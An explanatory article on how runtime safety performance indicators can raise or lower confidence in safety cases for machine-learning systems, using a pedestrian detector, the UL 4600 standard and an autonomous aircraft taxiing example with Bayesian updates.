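# Updating confidence in a safety case from runtime safety indicators in systems that use machine learning

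## Safety cases, confidence and runtime indicators

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies write safety cases for oil platforms, railways, aircraft and medical devices, usually so that a regulator or independent assessor can judge the system before it enters service. The broader term "assurance case" covers arguments about any critical property, including security. Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from analysis and tests before deployment. Measurements from live operation can also serve as evidence, and researchers have proposed several ways to use them to raise or lower confidence in the case. These measurements matter most for learning-enabled systems, which have at least one component produced by machine learning, because nobody can specify in advance everything such a component will do, and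 no test set covers every situation it will encounter.

*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) bases certification on claims, evidence and an argument. The claims specify the harms to consider and the acceptable degree of risk. The evidence is the results of analyses, reviews and tests, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claims. Under the older, standards-based approach, developers follow a prescribed process and produce prescribed evidence, while the claims and the argument stay largely implicit. This works well where technology changes slowly. Safety cases make all three elements explicit, and they began in Britain after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters.

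### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that a Swedish research project built as a demonstrator for a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains the complete safety case for its learned component. Radar picks up an object ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network examines the camera image and decides whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network compares the image with the training data and rejects unfamiliar shapes. If the image passes, the car brakes. Much simplified, the case looks like this:

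| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate |
| Sub-claim on missed pedestrians | The component identifies pedestrians whenever the radar reports a collision less than 4 seconds away |
| Sub-claim on ghost braking | The component rejects objects that do not resemble the training data |
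| Test evidence on missed pedestrians | Correct detection in 94.4% of images within 80 m; the requirement is 93% |
| Test evidence on ghost braking | 0.015 false detections per 100 images within 80 m; the limit is 0.1 |
| Assumption about operating conditions | Rural single-lane road, clear daytime weather, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, at most 70 km/h |

A claim either rests directly on evidence, as the two sub-claims do here, or breaks down into further claims. Confidence in a claim is the degree of belief that it is true. The share of pedestrians detected was about 98%, higher than the 94.4% score, because about 5,900 of the 158,066 images behind that score contain no pedestrian. There is also a trade-off between the two sub-claims. Without the second network, the detector scored 96.1% but exceeded the limit on false detections.

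SMIRK's full safety case includes a claim that the requirements will continue to hold in operation. The case supports this claim with a design feature, the network that rejects unfamiliar images and so leaves the braking to the driver, but with no measurements from operation.

### How evidence from before deployment loses force

An average score can conceal poor performance in conditions that are rare in the test data. Only 1,031 of SMIRK's 208,884 verification images show a partly hidden pedestrian, and the complete component detected 78% of those. On a road where hedges often partly hide people, the same software would miss far more pedestrians than its overall score suggests.

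Operating conditions also differ from test conditions. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describe a network that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. Its developers trained it in clear and overcast weather, and it had trouble with shadows, obscured markings and a runway intersection without a centerline. Ordinary software has the same weakness. Rushby expected violated assumptions to be the main source of failure in certified software, and cites a 2005 incident on a Boeing 777 near Perth. A navigation unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart algorithm assumed that at most one was faulty, and the autopilot responded to essentially random inputs.

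Changes to the software also affect a safety case. After a network is retrained, the old test results describe the previous version. One change can also force many others elsewhere in the case, a "ripple effect" that *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* attributes to a web of interdependent requirements, arguments and evidence. Tracing these effects has become a research problem in its own right, and *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) lists methods for finding which parts of a case an update or a persistent runtime alert affects.

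Changed use is harder to notice. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call it practical drift when operators gradually loosen safety margins to improve performance. They compare it to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit. Each relaxation seems harmless because no accident follows, and the accident-free record hides the added risk. Denney and Pai distinguish this from drift in the operating environment, which happens outside the system's boundary.

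### The dynamic safety case

Rushby had already proposed writing a safety case's assumptions formally enough for software to check them at runtime. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) went further and treated the case itself as something that changes during operation. Their paper, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, was the first to present this idea under the name "dynamic safety cases". In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli says the aim is to continuously compute confidence in the safety of ongoing operations and proactively update the reasoning about that safety.

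Engineers work in a cycle. They identify where the case is uncertain and choose variables relevant to that uncertainty, such as traffic density. They monitor those variables, analyze the data to revise confidence in the connected claims, and respond by changing the system, its environment or the case. Habli gives two examples of update rules. If traffic density exceeds the level assumed in the case, software removes the branch of the argument that depended on that assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a set value, software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence supporting it.

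The second rule assumes that confidence can be expressed as a number and computed from operational data. Habli's slides suggest Bayesian reasoning, with a question mark. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger, Stolte and colleagues (2024) object that the foundational work does not describe how to define the monitors, collect the data, link violations to the safety case or respond to them. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, on robots that work alongside people, calls practical applications "scarce". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still listed principled rules for revising claims from deployment evidence as future research.

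### What an indicator consists of

An indicator makes part of a claim measurable. Its metric is a quantity computed from observable data, and its threshold is the value the metric should not cross. The window is the time, or number of frames or operations, over which software computes the metric before comparing it with the threshold. Exposure is the number of occasions, hours or miles in which the failure could have occurred. A long window can have no exposure; for example, an hour of driving with no pedestrians provides no evidence about how often a detector misses them.

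Leading indicators warn of harm before it occurs, while lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already occurred. Denney and colleagues give examples of both for an aircraft that uses a camera to land. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Altitude violations during descent | Short landings |
| Threshold | None | At most 1 |
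| Window | 10 seconds | 10,000 landings |
| Exposure | All ten-second intervals from the top of descent to final approach | All landings |

The UL 4600 standard for autonomous products calls such an indicator a safety performance indicator (SPI) when it belongs to a particular claim in a safety case. An SPI violation is an observation or window in which the metric is on the wrong side of the threshold.

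The lagging indicator counts something close to the harm itself, but it may take years to accumulate enough landings. The leading indicator yields data on every flight, but its usefulness depends on how strongly altitude violations are linked to accidents. Learned detectors add a further difficulty, because counting their misses requires knowing the right answer. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, could count missed traffic cones because their simulator recorded where every cone stood. A car on a public road has no such record, so it needs a proxy, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, which Herd and Heinemann name as a leading indicator.

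Whether a system passes can depend on the threshold alone. SMIRK's requirements cover short runs of misses as well as single ones. In testing, SMIRK missed more than once in 2.3% of five-image sequences. This exceeds the 1% allowed by the requirement as written, but SMIRK passed because the results table uses a limit of 3%.

### Danger, change and belief

Operational data can help answer three easily confused questions: whether the current situation is dangerous, whether the failure rate has changed, and how much confidence to now place in the safety claim.

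Danger has to be assessed over the next few seconds. During taxiing, the system of Denney, Menzies and Pai forecasts how far the aircraft will stray from the centerline and how likely the aircraft is to exceed the allowed offset, so that the system can take a contingency action. The danger can be high even when nothing has gone wrong with the software, as when a child runs into the road in front of a car. Conversely, Rushby points out that a violated assumption does not always mean that failure is imminent, because the current situation may not depend on that assumption.

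Detecting a change in the failure rate requires comparing one period with another over many operations. Knowing whether the rate has changed is also not enough to decide how confident to be in the claim. Suppose that a case claims a detection rate of at least 93%. A fall from 98% to 95% deserves investigation, but the claim is still true. If the rate instead stays at 95% for a year, the claim has much more evidence behind it than at the start.

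According to *CUBICS* (2026), runtime monitors typically report whether the system has violated a constraint, but do not quantify confidence in the system's failure probability. Denney and Pai separate assessing risk during a mission from revising the risk estimate between missions.

### The Beta-binomial update

Engineers can express and update their beliefs using a standard Bayesian method, which Denney and Pai apply to aircraft. Let p be the probability that the system succeeds on a single trial, for example that it detects a pedestrian. Nobody knows p exactly, so engineers express what they believe about it as a probability distribution over its possible values. The distribution they hold before seeing new data is the prior, and combining the prior with the data gives the posterior.

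The Beta distribution is a convenient prior. Its density is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹, with parameters α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). Denney and Pai set α to the number of successes in testing and β to the number of failures. With 95 successes and 5 failures, the mean is 0.95.

Now a window of ten trials in operation brings 9 successes and 1 failure. For a given p, the binomial distribution makes the probability of that result 10p⁹(1 − p). Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this probability and rescales the product:

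p⁹⁴(1 − p)⁴ × p⁹(1 − p) = p¹⁰³(1 − p)⁵

The result is again a Beta distribution, with parameters 104 and 6, so updating means adding the new counts to the old ones. The mean becomes 104/110, about 0.945.

The mean estimates the success rate p, whereas confidence in the claim that p is at least 0.93 is the share of the distribution at or above 0.93. That share falls from 83% before the window to 78% after it. If all ten trials had succeeded, it would have risen to 89%.

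A window moves the estimate less when there is more earlier evidence. Ten new trials added to a hundred earlier ones carry one eleventh of the total weight. SMIRK's verification set has 152,186 images with a pedestrian within 80 m. If each counted as a trial, ten misses in a row on the road would lower the mean by about six thousandths of a percentage point. A test campaign with no failures would make β zero, which does not give a valid Beta distribution. Herd and Heinemann avoid this by starting from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

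The update assumes that trials are independent and that the failure rate stays constant across testing and operation. Independence means that, once p is known, the outcome of one trial does not help predict the next. Successive camera frames of the same half-hidden pedestrian violate this assumption. Denney and Pai therefore expect the safety case to include an argument that the tests represent actual operations, and they want the preconditions reconfirmed as data accumulate.

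If the rate does change, the old counts no longer reflect the system's current performance, but the update still averages them with the new ones. Suppose the success rate drops to 80% after the 95 successes and 5 failures in testing. A hundred further trials with 80 successes bring the mean to 175/200, or 0.875, which is still well above the true rate. The update assumes a constant failure rate, so engineers have to check for a change by other means before they rely on the result.

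## UL 4600: indicators that mark a claim true or false

UL 4600, a standard from the American standards organization UL, treats a claim as false if the metric for one of its SPIs crosses that SPI's threshold. This rule is simpler than the Beta-binomial update, which expresses confidence as a share of a probability distribution. The current edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision.

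*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable overall risk, and leaves the developer, as creator of the safety case, to define what is acceptable and argue that the vehicle achieves it. An SPI therefore checks a vehicle against its developer's own claims, using a threshold the developer chose.

### How a violation falsifies a claim

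UL 4600 defines an SPI as a metric that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case", as quoted by Ratiu and colleagues in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. Evidence has to support the metric, so its values come from measurement, not theory. The safety engineers Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane worked out this wording in 2021 because the older definition covered any performance metric related to safety, and people applied it too broadly, to metrics such as smooth cornering, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. Under the tighter definition, a metric with no threshold or no claim is only a key performance indicator, the ordinary management term for a measure of progress or quality.

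The threshold has to come from the safety case. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be good enough if the car's other sensors catch the rest, but dangerous if the car relies on the camera alone.

The standard assumes that if a claim is true, the metric in its safety performance indicator (SPI) is within its threshold. A violation therefore implies that the claim is false, but a claim can also be false while the metric is within its threshold. Ratiu and colleagues note that violations alone cannot expose every false claim, because an SPI does not catch every way in which its claim can fail and engineers can attach SPIs to only some of the claims in a large safety case.

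A small sample can make a false claim look true or a true claim look false. Suppose the claim is a detection rate of at least 93%, and software checks it over windows of ten pedestrians. One miss in ten gives 90%, so a window passes only if the detector misses nobody. If the true rate has fallen to 90%, the claim is false, but 35% of windows still pass. At a true rate of 95%, which satisfies the claim, 40% of windows violate the threshold. Longer windows reduce both errors but delay the warning.

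Many SPIs make sense only for a whole fleet. If a claim allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometers, a single incident in one car does not violate it. Engineers have to compare the fleet's total incidents with the total distance driven, and the car may have nothing to react to. An SPI differs in this way from an onboard safety monitor, which is meant to make the vehicle brake or stop.

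### Leading indicators, versions and updates

UL 4600 grades its provisions from mandatory to merely recommended. Ratiu and colleagues list the ones that deal with SPIs, among them these:

| Provision | Subject | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| 16.1.1 | Safety case | Include SPIs in it (mandatory) |
| 16.2.2.6.2 | Leading indicators | Not rely on lagging indicators alone |
| 6.5.1.3 | Accuracy of leading indicators | Compare their predictions with lagging results and recalibrate them (highly recommended) |
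| 9.1.4.6.3 | Configuration records | Link SPI data to the configuration that produced them |
| 14.6.2.2 | Software updates | Consider, when analyzing an update's effect on safety, whether the SPIs need updating too |
| 16.3.1 and 16.3.2 | Field data | Collect violations and metric data, and use them to improve the vehicle |

The provision on configuration records prevents engineers from overlooking a false claim when they pool data from different software versions. Suppose that two thirds of a fleet's pedestrian encounters involve an old version that detects 96% of pedestrians, and the rest involve a new version that detects 90%. The pooled rate is 94%, so the fleet meets a 93% threshold, although the claim is false for the new version. Engineers can see this only if each record includes the software version.

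An update can also make an indicator obsolete. If a new network's confidence scores use a different scale, a count of low-confidence detections no longer measures the same thing. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that predict how their surroundings will change, warns that successful adaptation is not evidence that the system is still safe after the update.

### The argument for relying on SPIs

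UL 4600 requires SPIs, but the reasons they should keep a safety case valid often remain implicit. Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom worked for the Volkswagen group, wrote out this reasoning as a separate argument. Three claims support its top claim, which is that the SPIs, as part of the company's safety management, keep a given safety case valid throughout the product's life.

The first is that engineers have chosen the SPIs well. Lagging SPIs have to capture every incident, loss and near miss of the whole vehicle, and leading SPIs have to predict losses early enough for the company to react. Engineers also need to revise the set whenever the vehicle, its surroundings or the safety case changes.

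Next, the company has to collect violations reliably, analyze them promptly, and look for the root cause of each one. How quickly it must do the analysis depends on exposure, since a defect in ten thousand cars causes harm sooner than the same defect in ten.

Finally, the response has to work. Engineers may revise the safety case or its SPIs, change the software or its training data, or restrict operation. Restrictions include lowering speeds, closing areas to the fleet and, in an extreme case, grounding all the vehicles.

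Ratiu and colleagues then identify eleven ways this argument could fail. The broadest is that in an open, changing environment, no set of SPIs may be enough to detect every way a safety case becomes invalid. Others are that a leading indicator may warn too late, engineers may not find the cause soon enough, or a restriction on driving may not be tight enough to prevent losses.

Another challenge is that nobody can guarantee in advance that the chosen leading indicators predict anything. A European Commission paper, summarized by the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs (2026), tested candidate SPIs on SHRP2, a collection of recordings of human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an "area under the curve" of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832. The first figure means that the metric ranks a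 randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

That result is too weak to support the argument, because a short distance between vehicles is expected just before most collisions. A leading SPI for a fleet has to show a rise in risk weeks or months ahead, while engineers can still change the software.

### Indicators for the indicators

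Ratiu and colleagues propose to watch for such failures with "meta-SPIs", which monitor how well the SPIs themselves work. There are eight:

| | What the meta-SPI detects | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system-level loss that no lower-level SPI foreshadowed | The SPIs gave no early warning |
| 2 | A violation at a higher-level claim with none at the claims below | The lower levels need more SPIs |
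| 3 | New violations of an SPI before engineers have finished analyzing the earlier ones | The company cannot keep up and needs immediate contingency measures |
| 4 | A violation with no conclusive cause | The vehicle needs better diagnostics |
| 5 | Recurring lower-level violations that further data do not explain | The analysis reveals neither a change in the vehicle nor a weakness in the SPIs |
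| 6 | Further violations of an SPI after the response to it | The response did not work |
| 7 | Surprise violations at higher levels after engineers have revised the lower-level SPIs | The revised SPIs still predict poorly |
| 8 | Further violations, of the same SPI or higher ones, after a restriction on driving | The restriction must be tighter, up to grounding the fleet |

If a car hit a cyclist while every SPI for detection, prediction and braking was within its threshold, Meta-SPI 1 would record this. The engineers would then know both that a collision happened and that their indicators miss at least one way an accident can happen.

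This meta-SPI can signal a problem only after a loss, and meta-SPI 2 only after a violation of a high-level claim. The safer the fleet, the longer engineers wait to learn whether their leading indicators work. Meta-SPI 3 is more practical because it needs only the dates on which violations arrived and analyses ended, and it can give warning before anyone is harmed. Ratiu and colleagues do not specify how many unexplained or repeated violations are too many, and a large fleet will always produce a few. They describe the set as incomplete and leave its validation to future work.

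### What true or false leaves out

The main advantage of the true-or-false rule is that it is easy to audit. Anyone with the data, the metric and the threshold can recompute whether a violation occurred, without accepting a prior or an expert's estimate of confidence. Software can also run this check. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* (Cârlan, 2023) describes a commercial tool that continuously evaluates SPIs from connected databases and test systems, then uses the results to evaluate the claims and the whole safety case.

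The drawback is that a claim can only be true or false, so its status doesn't show how much evidence supports it or how far the system has fallen below the threshold. If one fleet has kept its detection rate above 93% for a week and another has done so for two years, the claim is true for both, although the second fleet, given the same traffic, has about a hundred times as much evidence. The claim is also equally false for a fleet that slips to 92.9% for a month and one that falls to 60% and stays there.

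Engineers can recover the missing detail when they analyze a violation. Ratiu and colleagues match the response to the increase in risk, so the third fleet might get a software fix and the fourth might stop driving. But the rule does not provide a method for estimating that increase.

It is also unclear when a false claim becomes true again. If its status depends only on the latest window, the claim is true again as soon as a bad month is over, even if nobody has repaired anything. On Koopman and Kane's stricter reading, a violation means that the safety argument overlooked something and someone should update it.

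Sub-claims are meant to jointly establish the claim above them. If one is false, the argument no longer establishes the higher claim, but that claim may still be true. For example, a camera may miss more pedestrians than its developers assumed while the other sensors find them all. Ratiu and colleagues accept that low-level violations happen more often and matter less, because safety mechanisms and margins stop many deficits from spreading. Software that passed every "false" up to the top claim would mark the vehicle unsafe each time. To avoid this, the software needs to weigh how much a failed sub-claim matters, and two states are not enough for that. Graded methods, such as the one Herd and Heinemann tested on a traffic-cone detector, try to provide this weighting.

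Two states may still be enough for finding mistakes in an argument. If engineers designed a car assuming that it loses one data packet in a million, and it loses one in ten, they can see that the assumption is wrong without calculating a probability. The rule is much less suited to deciding whether a good record justifies more confidence, for example before a fleet expands.

### Choosing which claims to monitor

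Engineers also need a way to decide where SPIs belong. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the ESREL conference on safety and reliability, begins with expert opinion and ends with SPIs that use field data. Its example is a driving function for construction zones.

Experts first give each lowest-level claim two numbers between 0 and 1. "Decision" runs from rejection to acceptance, with 0.5 for undecided, and "confidence" measures how much information the expert has. The method converts them as follows:

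belief = decision + (confidence − 1)/2

disbelief = (confidence + 1)/2 − decision

uncertainty = 1 − belief − disbelief

The three values add up to 1, and substituting the first two formulas into the third shows that uncertainty is 1 − confidence. If an extreme decision would make belief or disbelief negative, the method moves the decision to the nearest permitted value. In the example, an expert fully accepts one claim with a confidence of 0.8, which would make disbelief −0.1, so the decision becomes 0.9.

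The next step uses these values to calculate belief and disbelief in the top claim. It applies rules from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning about evidence that separates disbelief from lack of knowledge. If a claim needs all its sub-claims to be true, its belief is the product of their beliefs, and its disbelief is 1 minus the product of their (1 − disbelief) values.

| Claim | Decision | Confidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
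|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first detection comes early enough to avoid a collision | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The controller plans motion that avoids collisions | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The controller minimizes errors and finds an optimal solution | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The steering and speed variables are well defined | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Engineers have analyzed behavior in varying road conditions | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
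| Top claim: the car passes construction zones without collisions or running off the road | | | 0.017 | 0.548 | 0.435 |

The experts did not lean toward rejecting any of the five claims, yet disbelief in the top claim is 0.548 and belief is below 0.02. This happens because the formulas multiply the values for the claims, treating the doubts about each as independent. Every added sub-claim with a belief below 1 therefore lowers belief in the top claim, so a more detailed safety case would score worse than a brief one with the same evidence.

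Laxman and colleagues use each claim's uncertainty to decide where to look further. Three of the five claims have an uncertainty above their limit of 0.2. For each of these, engineers write down defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt the claim, and try to answer them with new evidence or claims. One doubt about the steering and speed variables is that the controller's output may be saturated, meaning stuck at its upper or lower limit. Engineers can settle this only with data from the road, so they give the claim two SPIs, one for each limit. Another SPI tracks how often the car first detects an object with too little time left before a collision.

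Selecting claims by uncertainty alone finds those the experts know too little about, but it can miss claims they have good reason to think false. For example, if an expert rejects a claim with a decision of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.9, disbelief is 0.85 but uncertainty is only 0.1, so the claim stays below the limit and is not selected.

The four SPIs have named thresholds, but no values have been set for them, and field data has yet to be collected. The method helps engineers choose what to measure, but it has no formula for changing the belief values after a violation.

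### Safety cases for frontier AI models

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a Dynamic Safety Case Management System that uses SPIs for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Laxman and colleagues cite the proposal among recent work on keeping assurance cases current after deployment.

SPIs are harder to apply to AI misuse than to cars. A car company can usually count its collisions and the distance driven, but an AI company may never learn that someone used its model to cause harm, because a user who succeeds has good reason to hide it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes developing a safety case as an ongoing process. It says a case may need revision if, for example, someone discovers a clever jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) or the parts of a harmful plan that do not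 involve AI become easier. The second change could make a claim about overall risk false without changing any measurement of the model, so an SPI based only on the company's own logs would miss it.

Company policies are less specific than UL 4600. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying that it may update safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. The company could provide that detail by attaching a threshold to a claim before release. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) recommends a feedback mechanism between such policies and safety cases, so that each can lead to changes in the other.

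### In-service monitoring in vehicle rules

Monitoring automated vehicles after deployment is becoming a legal duty. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously and report on it, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties.

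Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not bind drivers or companies directly. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains that each country then starts its own process to incorporate all or part of the text. The notice lists a valid safety case and post-deployment monitoring among the draft's provisions. UN Regulation No. 185 governs vehicle approval. According to the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months, in January 2027, unless more than one fifth of the treaty's members object.

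The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how the draft technical regulation links monitoring to the safety case by requiring manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in operation, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and use what they learn to refine the hazards they have identified. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

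The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, and to have a safety management system. The United States has no equivalent federal rule. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, may add chapters on safety cases and continuous monitoring, and is taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

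Reporting an occurrence does not test a claim against a threshold. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments that would bring the UN texts closer to UL 4600. The proposed amendments include leading SPIs and an explicit path from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval. GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2029 as the deadline for final drafts of the next amendments.

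## Autonomous taxiing: updating barrier reliability and accident risk

Denney and Pai calculate how much the risk of an accident rises when safeguards fail more often than their developers expected, using the example of an aircraft that taxis without a pilot's input. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers along the runway centerline. The accident to prevent is a lateral runway overrun, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. Engineers count how often the safeguards fail in operation, update the estimated reliability of each one and recalculate the probability of an overrun. All the numbers in the example are illustrative.

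### Forecasting the next two seconds

An earlier paper by the same group, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), covers a shorter timescale. It develops "assurance measures" for a similar unmanned aircraft. An assurance measure is the probability that the system has a stated property, in this case that the aircraft is within 2 meters of the centerline.

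To calculate it, they built a dynamic Bayesian network, a probabilistic model of how uncertain quantities influence one another over time. The model combines the camera image, the neural network's estimates of position and heading, and a check for unusual images. It forecasts the aircraft's position over the next two seconds, in steps of a third of a second, because the aircraft could leave the runway about two seconds after crossing the 2-meter limit. The claim no longer holds if the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, a threshold based on engineering judgment about how to balance overruns against needless stops. Software turns the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

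In one simulator test, the neural network, trained only in clear weather, had to steer under an overcast sky. The Bayesian model detected 99% of the occasions when the aircraft was outside the limit, compared with 1% for the network's own position estimates. It also raised a false alarm on 20% of the occasions when the aircraft was within the limit. Asaadi and colleagues built the Bayesian model from about 37,000 images from the same simulator, so its performance on a real runway could be worse.

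Between missions, the 2024 method uses data from many taxi operations to revise the safety case's estimate of how often a safeguard works. An assurance measure can stop an aircraft in time, but it does not revise this estimate.

### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram shows how an accident could develop and what could stop it. Denney, Pai and Whiteside, in *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, describe bow ties from a safety case that the US aviation regulator approved for NASA drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Threats, the events that could start an accident, are on the left. The state in which operators have lost control of the danger is in the middle, and the harmful consequences are on the right. Prevention barriers are between the threats and the loss of control, and recovery barriers are between the loss of control and the consequences.

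The taxiing example covers a wet runway at dusk, with low visibility, no crosswind and a speed of 25 knots:

| Part of the bow tie | Taxiing example |
|---|---|
| Threats | The controller malfunctions and steers away from the centerline; the centerline markings are obscured or not visible |
| Prevention barriers | Runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy, perception failover |
| Hazard | The aircraft strays farther from the centerline than allowed |
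| Recovery barrier | Emergency braking |
| Consequence | Lateral runway overrun |

Denney and Pai call the middle event the hazard. In the drone safety case, that event is the "top event", and "hazard" means the risky activity. Perception failover disengages the neural network when the aircraft's position deviates too far or for too long.

Denney, Pai and Johnson, in *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS*, give the formulas that connect these parts. A threat leads to the hazard only if every barrier in its path fails:

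P(path) = P(threat) × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the reliabilities of the barriers. If two threats have path probabilities A and B, the hazard has probability A + B − AB, where the last term avoids counting twice the occasions on which both paths occur. The hazard in turn causes an overrun only if the recovery barrier fails:

P(overrun) = P(hazard) × (1 − r of emergency braking)

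Suppose the markings are obscured in 5% of operations and perception failover works 75% of the time. Then the markings are obscured and failover fails in 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25% of operations. The remaining barriers make an overrun much less likely than that.

Strictly, the reliabilities in these formulas are what Denney and colleagues call "integrities". A barrier's integrity is the probability that it does not fail dangerously, whereas harmless failures also count against its reliability. The two are equal if every failure is dangerous, which is the cautious assumption.

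The multiplication is valid only if barriers fail independently of one another and of the threats. The drone paper lists five barriers against a midair collision, with their reliabilities: ground surveillance (0.99), avoidance maneuvers (0.99), emergency procedures (0.5), an independent flight abort (0.999) and the pilot's actions (0.9). Under the formula, the probability that all five fail is 5 in a billion. If the drone cannot avoid an aircraft that surveillance has missed, the second barrier fails whenever the first does, and the probability becomes 100 times higher. On the runway, standing water could both hide the markings and lengthen the braking distance. Denney and colleagues acknowledge such common causes and propose representing them with conditional probabilities.

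### From the diagram to the claims

The argument in the safety case follows the same structure. Its top claim is that the risk of an overrun is acceptable. Lower claims support this by stating that each barrier works as well as stated and that each threat is no more frequent than stated. Indicators are attached to these lower claims. Denney and Pai's assurance-case software, AdvoCATE, imports operational data and marks each indicator green or red.

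In a 2023 talk, Denney and colleagues presented rules for using these colors to set the color of the claim above. Under the strict version, one red sub-claim turns that claim red. The bow tie lets engineers make a finer judgment by calculating how much a failed barrier raises the probability of an overrun and comparing the result with the level the regulator approved.

### Updating the estimates after ten operations

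Before deployment, perception failover succeeds in 24 of 32 flight tests. The Beta-binomial update described earlier gives a prior of Beta(24, 8), with a mean of 0.75. After deployment, the operators want each aircraft to spend less time on the runway, so they let the neural network stay engaged through larger deviations than the safety case specified.

Denney and Pai insist that the definition of a failure should stay the same. If the network disengages later than the original requirement allows, this counts as a failure even though the operators intended the delay. Otherwise the operators could relax a barrier without the extra failures appearing in the data.

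The next ten operations in these conditions bring four failures. Since the markings must have been obscured each time the barrier failed, Denney and Pai also update the probability of that threat:

| | Before operation | After ten operations |
|---|---|---|
| Perception failover | Beta(24, 8) | Beta(30, 12) |
| Mean reliability | 0.75 | 0.714 |
| Obscured markings | Beta(10, 190) | Beta(14, 196) |
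| Mean probability per operation | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| Overruns per 100,000 operations | 1.60 | 2.39 |
| Risk category | 4D (low) | 4D (low) |

The risk category comes from a grid that combines five levels of severity with five levels of probability. An overrun is in the second-lowest severity level, 4, and D is the second-lowest probability level. Each probability level covers a wide range, so an increase of about half doesn't change the category. Denney and Pai say the relaxed barrier may be acceptably safe if judged by the category alone.

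They therefore add a finer measure, the risk ratio, which is the current probability of an event divided by its approved baseline. A ratio above 1 means that the risk has increased. Here it is 2.386/1.5998, or about 1.49.

Ten operations are weak evidence for that increase. If the barrier's reliability were still 0.75, four or more failures would occur by chance in 22% of sets of ten operations. After the update, confidence that the barrier is at least as reliable as its design estimate of 0.75 falls from 53% to 32%. The paper doesn't report these percentages, but they follow from its numbers. The update also combines tests of the original barrier with operations of the relaxed one, as if both had the same reliability. The operations alone give a reliability estimate of 0.60.

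The 2023 talk proposed a simpler rule. Engineers multiply the expected failure probability by the number of new operations, round to the nearest whole number, and keep the old estimate unless the failures exceed that limit. For perception failover the limit is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which rounds to 2 or 3. Four failures exceed either limit, so the new failure probability is (8 + 4)/(32 + 10), or 0.286, the same as in the Bayesian update. But if engineers update the estimate only after windows that exceed the limit, it leaves out the better windows and tends to rise even when the barrier has not changed.

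### Relaxing the second barrier

The operators then relax another safeguard by tolerating larger deviations from the centerline. Emergency braking therefore starts later, and its estimated reliability falls to 0.96. The probability of an overrun rises to about 24 per 100,000 operations. This raises the risk category to 4C (medium), which violates the approved level of safety.

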